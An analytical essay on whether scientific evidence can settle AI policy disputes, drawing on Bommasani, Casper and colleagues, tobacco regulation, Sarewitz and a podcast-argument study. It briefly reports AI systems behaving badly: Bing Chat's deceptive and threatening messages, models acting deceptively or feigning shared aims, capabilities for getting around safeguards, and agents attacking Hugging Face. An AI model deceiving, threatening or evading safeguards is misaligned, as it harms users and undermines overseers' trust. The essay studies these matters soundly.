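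Researchers already disagree about thresholds for computing power. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found that some researchers defend such thresholds, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. He also found no agreement about tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not settled what that is.

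Direct tests of a capability can mislead. Karnofsky points out that a model may fail a test and then succeed when someone words the request differently, retrains it or gives it better tools. It may also pass because it has memorised similar problems. He doubts that anyone can ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a person who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may never accept a reassuring result.

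A condition may also come true without anyone responding. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the post, AI models have since met or nearly met all of them, and development has continued. The triggers were chosen with hindsight and no company or government had agreed to them, which weakens the evidence. But the example does show why a blueprint would need a way to hold people to it.

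Bommasani has a good reply to the objection that the disagreement only moves to other questions. He would concentrate on questions that depend heavily on scientific expertise, such as which evaluations to trust, and leave aside ideological ones, such as whether this is a good time to regulate AI. Researchers who rank the risks differently can still want better measurements. They can also agree on a procedure before they agree on the result. Bommasani's example is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* described as the accepted way to judge the risks of openness even though experts disagreed about its size. He thinks a broad discussion of thresholds would produce better options, such as combining computing power with test results. He adds that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached a consensus only after sustained effort.

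The reply works well for disputes about measurement. If two laboratories test the same model and get different results, they can compare their methods and run the test again. The reply works less well for the "more than 10%" in Karnofsky's example. Lowering that figure to 1% would bring in the restrictions sooner, and no experiment can determine how large a chance of mass killing a society should accept. Bommasani himself says the choice of how much burden to place on developers goes beyond science.

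### What became of the plan

The seventeen called for a series of meetings to work towards four milestones: a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and the blueprint. Casper and colleagues called these milestones "unworkably vague" and thought existing work arguably met them already. Song presented the plan to other researchers in October 2024 and invited them to a discussion group the same afternoon. There is little public record of the meetings after that, and the seventeen do not appear to have published a blueprint.

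A year later Bommasani wrote of "a complete void on consensus formation" in AI policy. He counted the *Science* paper among several that had made progress on specific topics, but said that such papers could not replace a large and open process. He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to try one. It could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that aim at consensus, hold debates on the main disagreements, and survey its members before and after the conference. The 2024 statement had largely assumed that discussion brings researchers closer together, and the surveys would give some indication of whether it does.

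Research on marginal risk has gone further, at least for cybersecurity. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter, Song and colleagues (2025) divided a cyberattack into seven steps, from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. They rated AI's effect on each step on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstration in research papers, early real cases, and large-scale use. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research settings, while criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example in phishing and deepfake fraud.

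Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Song had also worked on the 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues, which was more optimistic about defenders. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one looked only at open models and the search for software flaws. Song had warned in her talk that researchers would have to keep repeating these analyses as models improved, and by late 2026 the evidence had changed again. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations now commonly find high-risk capabilities, including capabilities for cyberattacks and for getting around safeguards.

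Researchers also have some evidence about a response that Guo and colleagues had recommended, giving defenders early access to new models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave some firms access to a frontier model. Those firms disclosed more software flaws, with no detectable loss of quality and no slowdown in repairs, although attackers can also learn where to look from the extra disclosures.

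An entry on cyberattacks would therefore be much easier to write now than in 2024, but harder to agree on. In 2024, a sceptic could have accepted strict rules for a model that was dangerously good at hacking, believing they would never apply. Anyone who accepts those rules now has to expect them to take effect.

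## The view that waiting for strong evidence takes a side

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues answered the seventeen and others who wanted strong evidence before governments regulate AI. They agreed that policy needs evidence, but argued that the existing evidence is skewed and that waiting for more evidence can make it harder to get.

The people they were answering, who disagreed about a great deal, included Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who appealed to science when he vetoed SB 1047. Another was Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who thought there was too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify new policy. So a demand for evidence can delay rules on both catastrophes and the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

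### How the evidence is skewed

AI companies decide much of what outsiders learn about their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes produced deceptive and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues attribute this kind of silence partly to the law. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because someone who sues can obtain the documents and use them in court. This also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, since they would then have no such documents to hand over.

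Researchers also know more about what is easy to measure. They can easily check whether a chatbot will insult an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. Models trained this way still describe different groups in subtly different terms, which is harder to detect. An unprecedented disaster provides no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

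They also worry about who produces the evidence. They cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. They point out that five of the seventeen had business interests that the September 2024 statement did not disclose, including a vice-presidency at Meta. The seventeen later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

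These are good reasons to distrust the published evidence, but weaker reasons to think it understates the danger. Companies sometimes publish results that count against them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. An easy test, such as a set of biology questions, can also exaggerate a danger.

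### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues' main historical example is the tobacco industry. As *The California Report* recounts, strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally linked the two in 1964. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but one executive explained that "doubt is our product." The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported organisations that would call for more studies.

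The later fight over second-hand smoke is more relevant to standards of evidence, because the tobacco industry tried to set the standard itself. Philip Morris hired lawyers and public relations firms to promote what it called "sound science". According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001), the company also helped form a coalition meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers.

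The tobacco industry wanted governments to disregard any study that did not show a *relative risk* greater than two. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people not exposed to it. *The Science for Profit Model*, a study of how corporations influence science, puts the relative risk from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so governments would have disregarded even an accurate study. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) concluded that the standards Philip Morris promoted in Europe would have made it impossible to find second-hand smoke harmful.

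The test ignores how common a disease is. Suppose a disease kills 100 of every 1,000 unexposed people and 130 of every 1,000 exposed people. The relative risk is 1.3, so a government using the test would ignore thirty extra deaths per 1,000 exposed people. If a rarer disease killed one in 1,000 people without exposure and three in 1,000 with it, the relative risk would be 3, and the government would take notice of two extra deaths per 1,000. A legislator who adopted this standard would have decided against regulating second-hand smoke before reading any studies.

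Tobacco companies were still arguing this way decades later. When the British government considered standardised cigarette packaging, two of them judged the published studies by "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria", according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. They also left out the industry's own highly relevant research on packaging.

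Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations, about tobacco, climate and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. All three speakers want more evidence before anyone acts, and they sound alike, but an honest sceptic and a paid one would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. If they had included false alarms, some of the people asking for more evidence would have been right.

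The comparison with tobacco is also limited by a difference in evidence. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, describes an industry that set out to undermine evidence that was already compelling and peer-reviewed. Scientists have no comparable body of evidence that people will lose control of AI, and those with no financial stake disagree about whether this will happen. *The California Report* says it does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies, many of which have published thresholds at which they promise to act. The comparison is most convincing on disclosure, since any company that knows more than its regulator and expects to lose money from regulation has a reason to withhold what it knows.

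### Rules that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules would help governments understand AI better.

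They propose fifteen process measures, none of them tied to a particular risk:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems.
- Developers would document each system's intended uses, the risks that their own staff and independent assessors found, and their plans for reducing those risks. They would also document the system's effects after release, their security, their computing power and any procedure for shutting the system down.
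- Regulators would see these documents in full and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors'.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect and reward whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute.

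Requiring documents removes the legal advantage of not writing things down. Letting courts compare them gives each developer a reason to be at least as careful as its competitors. Whistleblowers would be a check on developers who leave things out. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries and concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they offer money, anonymity, protection and advice. But everyone they studied had come forward, so the cases are weaker evidence of what would persuade people who stay silent.

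Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computing power, which the seventeen had criticised. A government that uses a poor threshold to decide which models to ban may ban harmless ones, whereas one that uses it to decide which models developers must register will make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call this burden "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI. But they should have compared it with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which might also be small.

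### Why the same evidence can lead to different policies

Adding one term to the arithmetic behind the blueprint gives a simple rule for this comparison. Action is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is still the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *C* the cost of acting, and *s* is the share of the harm that the action would prevent. Better evidence can improve the estimates of all four. But the rule treats a dollar spent on an unnecessary law as exactly as bad as a dollar lost in a disaster that a law would have prevented, and many people do not.

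In this example with invented numbers, two legislators, Maya and Tom, are considering a law that would require a licence for the most powerful AI models. They agree that there is a 2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, that the law would prevent half the damage, and that it would cost $8 billion. The expected benefit is 2% × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $10 billion. This is more than the $8 billion cost, so the law is worth passing under the rule.

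Maya thinks it is especially bad for a government to leave people exposed to a danger it could have reduced, so she counts every dollar of prevented damage twice. That makes the law worth $20 billion to her, and she votes for it. Tom is more worried about false alarms. He thinks an unnecessary law would entrench large companies and be hard to repeal, so he counts its cost twice if the disaster was never going to happen. Because there is a 98% chance of that, his expected cost is about $15.8 billion, and he votes against the law.

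Neither Maya nor Tom has misread the evidence. Maya will support the law if the probability of disaster is above 0.8%, and Tom will if it is above about 3.1%. If new research convinced them both that the figure was 5%, they would both vote for the law, and at 0.5% they would both vote against it. But if the research showed only that the figure was 1.9% rather than 2%, they would disagree as much as before. Shared evidence leads them to the same policy only if it moves their estimate above both thresholds or below both.

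A demand for strong evidence takes a side in the sense that, much like Tom's way of counting, it requires a higher probability before anyone acts. That may still be the right side, and Maya might also do well to wait if better evidence is due within months and the law would be hard to undo.

### The case for waiting

The history of tobacco suggests that laws can come too early as well as too late. The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line caution on cigarette packets, and tobacco companies had lobbied to keep it that short. *The California Report* adds that weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states. A government that regulates AI before it understands the risks could likewise pass a weak law that blocks a better one.

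The report's history of the internet supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers were warning about security by the 1970s, but the network's basic design changed little. In 1988 a student's program got out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The flaws it exposed persisted as the internet became a commercial technology. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, whether a government makes them or leaves them to engineers.

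Unlimited precaution has its own weakness. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, *p* × *H* × *s* will exceed almost any cost, even if *p* is a guess of one in a billion. The rule would then justify nearly every restriction on AI, including one that delayed a cure for some other deadly threat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* Casper and colleagues quote, object that there are no past data to check an estimate of *p* for such a catastrophe. If they are right, the rule can justify neither drastic action nor waiting. Casper and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because their fifteen measures are fairly cheap and do not depend on any one catastrophe.

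Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, makes a broader argument for restraint in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He points out that AI systems are already subject to the laws that govern other computer systems, and thinks governments should go beyond those laws only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Otherwise, he argues, they may waste effort on ineffective rules, help established companies shut out competitors, and make the United States less competitive. He gives no figures for these effects. His examples of false alarms are GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people called too dangerous to release, and the fear that deepfakes would swing the 2024 US presidential election.

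Casado acknowledges that he has a financial interest in the outcome. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said at a conference that Brice (2024) covered in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. Dawn Song, who shared some of his concern, counted 120 federal proposals on AI in the previous year and another 600 in the states, and complained that lawmakers were rushing them without considering the consequences.

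Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, such as the first internet worms. This is a much harder test to pass than the one Kapoor and colleagues used. They counted sexual images made without consent as a considerable marginal risk of open models, but these images might fail Casado's test because people were already making them with Photoshop.

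He also wrote that talk of marginal risks was still mostly hypothetical. That reasonably described AI-driven hacking in December 2024, but not after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Even so, the attack does not show that SB 1047 or any other particular law would have prevented it.

### What the two views now share

The seventeen and Casper and his colleagues have moved close together on transparency and testing. By July 2025 the seventeen also wanted companies to disclose more, outsiders to test models, and governments to track harms after release. They cited *Pitfalls* on the misuse of evidence-based policy. *The California Report*, which several of them helped to write, recommends whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, both among the fifteen measures. In their own paper, Casper and his colleagues had thanked Bommasani and Song for discussions,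 so the two groups were talking, but this does not establish who persuaded whom.

Maya and Tom could probably agree on transparency too. Suppose a disclosure law would cost $50 million and prevent only 1% of the damage from their $1 trillion disaster. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, the law's expected benefit is $200 million. Tom would count the cost as at most $100 million, so he and Maya would both vote for the law.

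But some of the fifteen measures go further than a disclosure law. If courts can compare a developer's documents with its competitors', judges may come to treat the most cautious company's practices as the standard for liability. Developer liability was Casado's main objection to SB 1047. In reply to a similar worry, Casper and colleagues say that process rules would lead to stricter ones only if the information they produced persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer about legislation, but judges could raise the standard without any new law.

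Casado's condition also makes no exception for laws meant to measure the risk, so a government could not pass a new law to obtain the evidence that AI companies hold. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, from a16z, likewise calls for any new law to define marginal risks clearly.

The seventeen do not have this problem, but they still disagree with Casper and colleagues about mandatory testing and bans. In 2025 the seventeen asked governments to encourage testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. The seventeen also set a high standard in 2024 for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues consider poor understanding a legitimate reason to delay a ban but "not necessarily decisive", so they could support a ban even when the seventeen would consider the evidence too weak.

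## The view that science cannot settle conflicts over values and power

Both the seventeen and Casper and colleagues expect better evidence to improve AI policy, and they disagree mainly about what governments should do before they have it. Other scholars doubt that missing evidence is the main reason people disagree. Daniel Sarewitz, then at Arizona State University, made this argument in detail in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He observed that governments had paid for much research to settle disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and other environmental problems, and that the disputes had often grown worse as the research accumulated.

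### How sound research can prolong a dispute

Sarewitz argues that even sound research can fail to settle a dispute. A problem like climate change involves weather, energy, farming, public health and economic development, and researchers in each field produce sound findings about it. Nobody can combine these into one complete picture, so anyone who describes the problem has to choose which findings matter. People choose according to their values, so people with different values can give different descriptions that are equally accurate. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research may not help, because it gives both sides more findings to choose from.

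One of his examples is the argument that countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to reduce the damage from extreme weather. In 2004, climate models suggested that warming might make such weather more common, but records from the past century did not clearly show an increase. Disaster researchers attributed the rising losses to economic growth, denser populations and land use. Someone who wanted to cut emissions could cite the models, and someone who preferred stricter planning rules could cite the disaster research, without either getting the science wrong. The evidence that warming worsens extreme weather is much stronger now, which removes some of the freedom people had to choose which research to cite.

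Sarewitz also thinks that scientists' training and values tend to go together. In 2001 the ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported that genes from genetically modified corn had spread into native Mexican varieties, although Mexico had banned the modified corn. Wayne Parrott, who worked on engineering crops, called the study worthless because it relied on a preliminary test. Allison Snow, who studied how genes spread from crops to their wild relatives, also saw flaws in the methods but thought half of the paper was well supported. Parrott judged the study by the standards of genetic engineering, while Snow was interested in what it implied for other plants. Scientists on both sides accused their opponents of serving industry or activists, but Sarewitz thinks they would have disagreed even without any conflicts of interest.

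Research can even increase uncertainty. The US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and needed to know how fast water seeped through the rock. For more than a decade its studies gave a rate of 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet the safety standard. Under outside pressure, the department then dug a tunnel, and 300 metres down scientists found traces of Cold War bomb tests. Water must have reached that depth in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate between 1 and 30 millimetres a year, and attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results.

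Congress and President George W. Bush approved the next stage of the project in 2002 anyway. Sarewitz takes this as a sign that politicians can decide without scientific agreement, and he compares it to the presidential election of 2000. Officials in Florida certified a lead of 537 votes out of almost six million and left uncounted more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. In a later unofficial recount, the winner depended on the rules for a valid ballot. Sarewitz imagines a panel of statisticians, engineers and psychologists trying to find the true result, and doubts that it could have satisfied everyone. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the outcome.

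The comparison is seriously flawed because a court can decide who becomes president but not whether water will reach a container of nuclear waste. Likewise, a government could choose an AI policy through a legitimate process and still suffer a disaster it had judged unlikely. Politics did not settle the dispute over Yucca Mountain either, since Barack Obama's administration halted the project in 2010.

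Sarewitz's cases are also poor evidence that research *causes* disputes to get worse. High-stakes questions attract both researchers and political opponents, so research and hostility could grow together even if neither affected the other. He has a much better case for the weaker claim that research will not end a dispute between people who want different things.

### The same argument about AI

Both sides can already support their positions with findings from AI research that can all be correct at once. An advocate of open models can cite Kapoor and colleagues on searches for software flaws, and an opponent can cite them on sexual images made without consent. Someone who thinks the field takes extinction seriously can cite the AI Impacts survey, while a critic of that view can cite the UCL survey.

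The design of a test can also affect what researchers find. Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, about the importance of family in several nearly equivalent ways. The answers changed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Someone who tried only one wording could have mistaken the effect of that wording for a stable value of the model. Johnson recommends reporting the whole spread of answers, which suggests that better measurement can solve part of this problem.

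Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more radical criticism in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL, explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The movements include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good through evidence and reason; and longtermism. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, their historical argument starts with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and connects AGI to eugenics through transhumanism.

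Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the enthusiasts who want to speed up AI and the "doomers" who fear it share these origins. If Torres is right, a debate between them about how to reach AGI safely leaves out people who don't want anyone to build it.

The historical argument proves little about the danger of AI. Galton also introduced correlation into statistics, and people still use it regardless of their opinion of him. Gebru and Torres make a better argument in an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, where they point out that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as "AGI". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* refers to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI capable of creating $100 billion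 in profits. That threshold is measurable, but reaching it would not show whether the system was safe. Still, evaluators can test a particular model for a particular ability, such as breaking into a computer, without defining AGI.

### How AI safety built its own standards

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine the money and institutions behind these ideas. They describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In 2022 it received a large sum from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but many of the organisations and projects it had supported had already expanded the community's influence.

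Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums. The student could learn from the same people both what to worry about and what counts as good evidence. Members of the community also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so a legislator who consulted an expert from each might hear the same community's judgment from all three.

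Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by working outside it, but may also have lost some of its strengths. For example, they could study a subject that few university departments took seriously, but a forum post does not have to satisfy a hostile reviewer from another field.

None of this shows whether the community's claims are true. Money affects which questions researchers study and who gets to answer them, but researchers with wealthy funders may still be right. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, although that field has its own conferences, funders and moral commitments. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how unusual AI safety is.

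The more lasting problem is that a debate limited to scientific evidence can exclude legitimate objections. Sarewitz gives the example of genetically modified food, which World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict only on the basis of scientific risk assessments. In many European countries, a majority said they would not buy such food even if they knew it was safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. They distrusted the motives of multinational companies and worried about the future of European farming, and these concerns had no place in an argument about levels of risk. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* also points out that scientific debates are often restricted to people with credentials.

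A law that allowed governments to act only on measured marginal risk could have the same effect. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors objected in 2023 to the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Researchers can document both, but a test of what a model adds to existing dangers would miss them. The workers who filter disturbing outputs would probably also be left out of the testers' meetings.

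### The reply from defenders of AI safety

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres treats a loose set of beliefs as a single ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both belong to the supposed bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan, who defends the movement, concedes that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom state.

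Brennan's main point is that the two sides disagree about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". In Brennan's view, someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within 30 years has good reason to make it a priority, while someone who does not will worry more about climate change.

Whether Brennan is right depends on how likely extinction is. With about 8 billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a person who cares only about people now living could reasonably want to spend a great deal on preventing it. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths, and extinction would then be a priority only for someone who also gives great weight to people who might be born later. Most people who work on AI safety think the risk is closer to 1% than to one in a billion, so their position does not require longtermism.

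This makes part of the dispute over priorities more factual than Gebru and Torres suggest, so evidence may help resolve it. But Brennan's reply does not address the objection to a few companies deciding whether to build AGI. Someone could accept that the risk is 1% and conclude that the companies should stop, or that safety researchers should not help them continue.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, offers a different defence. He points out that the community has members from many countries and professions, including some who build AI and could lose money if governments restrict it. He thinks this makes it harder to dismiss as a fringe group. But some of this breadth results from his definition of the community, which includes people who fear AI will worsen existing social problems and would therefore cover many AI ethics researchers.

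### The case for keeping communities separate

If values influence which facts researchers notice, research may benefit from having several communities with different values. A single community may settle on a method or an assumption too early. AI safety researchers might never have studied loss of control if they had needed approval from people who considered it science fiction, and AI ethics researchers might have neglected facial recognition if they had needed to show first that it threatened human survival.

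Yucca Mountain shows the danger of early agreement. For a decade, the scientists who studied the seepage rate worked mainly for the department that wanted to build there, and their estimates agreed closely. Sarewitz doubts that they distorted the results on purpose, but they had little reason to question a low figure. If the government had measured success by how much the experts agreed, it would have counted a range that was probably wrong as a success.

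Separation alone would not have corrected the error, though, because outsiders also had to follow the department's work closely and have enough influence to get the tunnel dug. Compartmentalized coexistence, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it, would protect different lines of research but give each field little chance to find the other's mistakes. Most AI safety and AI ethics papers do not engage with the other field as closely as those outsiders followed the department, so the two fields may have diversity without mutual criticism.

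### Ozone, acid rain and climate change

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is the most obvious counterexample to Sarewitz's view. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Researchers from many countries combined their findings in a large assessment in the mid-1980s, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

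Sarewitz accepts that ozone is the best candidate for a success, but he doubts that science deserves all the credit. Scientists could blame a single group of chemicals, which made the problem easier than most. Diplomats were receptive to restrictions before researchers had answered the major questions, and DuPont had developed substitutes, so companies could support a phase-out. Scientists broadly agreed before the treaty that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but they confirmed the cause of the hole over Antarctica only around the time governments signed.

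The United States dealt with acid rain differently. Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980, which spent about half a billion dollars over the next decade. Yet Congress passed a law in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations without waiting for the programme's final assessment. The law let power companies trade pollution permits, which made the cuts cheaper. The research had helped people understand the problem, but the law was a political bargain that Congress might have struck with less research.

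Scientists reached a consensus on climate change, but the political dispute continued. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has summarised the research for governments since 1990. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), which restates Sarewitz's thesis for general readers, argued that after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research the controversy was more bitter than ever. It also attributed this to the failed Copenhagen climate conference, partisanship in Congress and mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report, so the amount of research was only one possible cause.

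*Climate sensitivity* is the average warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Sarewitz was struck by how little the standard estimate of it had changed. The range that the IPCC endorsed in 2001, 1.5 to 4.5°C, was older than the panel and had stood for more than two decades when he wrote. Another method gave a range of 1.0 to 9.3°C. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4.0°C, so research did eventually reduce the uncertainty. But it could not settle how governments should divide the cost of cutting emissions between rich and poor countries.

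### What happens when people learn that scientists agree

Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examined whether correcting this misunderstanding would change people's other views. Some of the 10,527 participants saw a message saying that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real. Others saw a version adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis.

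Većkalov and colleagues found that the basic message substantially reduced misperceptions. The effect size, *d*, was 0.47, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. This means the average person who read the message had a more accurate view than roughly 68% of those who had not. The message also slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it. For worry, the upper end of the likely range was only 0.10, which would make the average reader more worried than about 54% of those who had not read the message. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, although earlier experiments in the United States had found one. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

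The experiment offers some evidence for each side of the argument. Većkalov and colleagues found that the messages were more effective among people who started with greater misperceptions, including people on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists. This counts against the idea that scientific facts inevitably drive opponents further apart. But although people learned what scientists thought, they did not become more willing to support a policy.

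The participants were members of the public, recruited online without random sampling, and they read a short message rather than working through evidence. Researchers who spend months on a joint study may react differently. The message also described an existing agreement, whereas AI researchers have no similar agreement about the risk of extinction, since their estimates vary so widely.

### Which conditions hold for AI

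Ozone depletion was easier to address than climate change because researchers could identify one main cause, companies could sell a substitute, and governments were already willing to act. Acid rain was also easier because it came from a fairly small number of large polluters, and permit trading let them choose how to comply. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions affects almost everyone who drives, farms or heats a house.

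AI as a whole resembles climate change in this respect. A wrongful arrest, a chatbot that helps a terrorist and a system that escapes control have different causes, and no single finding could settle what to do about all of them. But some narrower problems look more like ozone depletion. Researchers can identify the image models that people use to make sexual pictures of others without consent, and test whether a safeguard prevents that use.

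Substitutes for frontier AI models are harder to find. A company that has spent billions on one cannot simply sell a safer product that does everything the dangerous one does. Cheap and reliable safeguards could help in a similar way to DuPont's chemicals, because they would let companies keep most of their revenue. Such safeguards would work better for closed models than for open ones.

Governments also differ in their willingness to act. By early 2025 the European Union had adopted far more of Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures than the United States, although legislators in both could read the same research. A joint study might therefore influence EU law but not US law.

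Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics compete for money and attention, whereas people trying to save the ozone layer did not have to choose between that and a competing ozone problem. This is perhaps the largest difference between the two cases. A study that proved one AI danger real could make the other field feel more threatened. Agreement on the size of each risk would be more useful if the two fields had already agreed how to divide the money.

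Sarewitz wanted people to argue openly about values before they turned to science. He suggested, half playfully, a "quiet period" in bitter disputes, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public would also have to state their values and interests. Researchers planning a joint study of AI could similarly write down beforehand which harms they put first, who pays them and which policy they would support under each possible result. If two of them would support different laws whatever the study found, they could learn that quickly, without doing the study.

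## Why researchers and policymakers disagree

If Brennan is right that AI safety researchers and their critics disagree mainly about facts, more research should bring them closer. Sarewitz would expect them to want different things and so to keep disagreeing. One way to find out who is right is to collect and sort the reasons people give when they argue about AI in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) did this for the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, technology executives and other public figures.

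### Sorting the arguments

Koçak and colleagues used 491 of the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They collected 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one, and sorted the premises into five types:

- A *factual* premise describes how things are or have been. For example, nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely.
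- A *forecast* predicts something, such as that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- A *causal* premise connects a cause to an effect. One guest claimed that personal AI assistants would protect their owners by filtering out manipulative messages.
- A *definitional* premise fixes the meaning of a term, such as that claims nobody can test are speculation and not science.
- An *evaluative* premise is a judgment of value, such as that contact with other people is better than contact with a machine.

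Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarised each guest's views and broke them down into conclusions and premises. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About 43% of the evaluative premises were unstated, so a search for explicit statements would have missed many of the guests' values.

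Koçak and colleagues next compared opposing arguments by pairing each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones. They dropped pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, which left 9,182. The models then checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair, and classified 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as conflicting.

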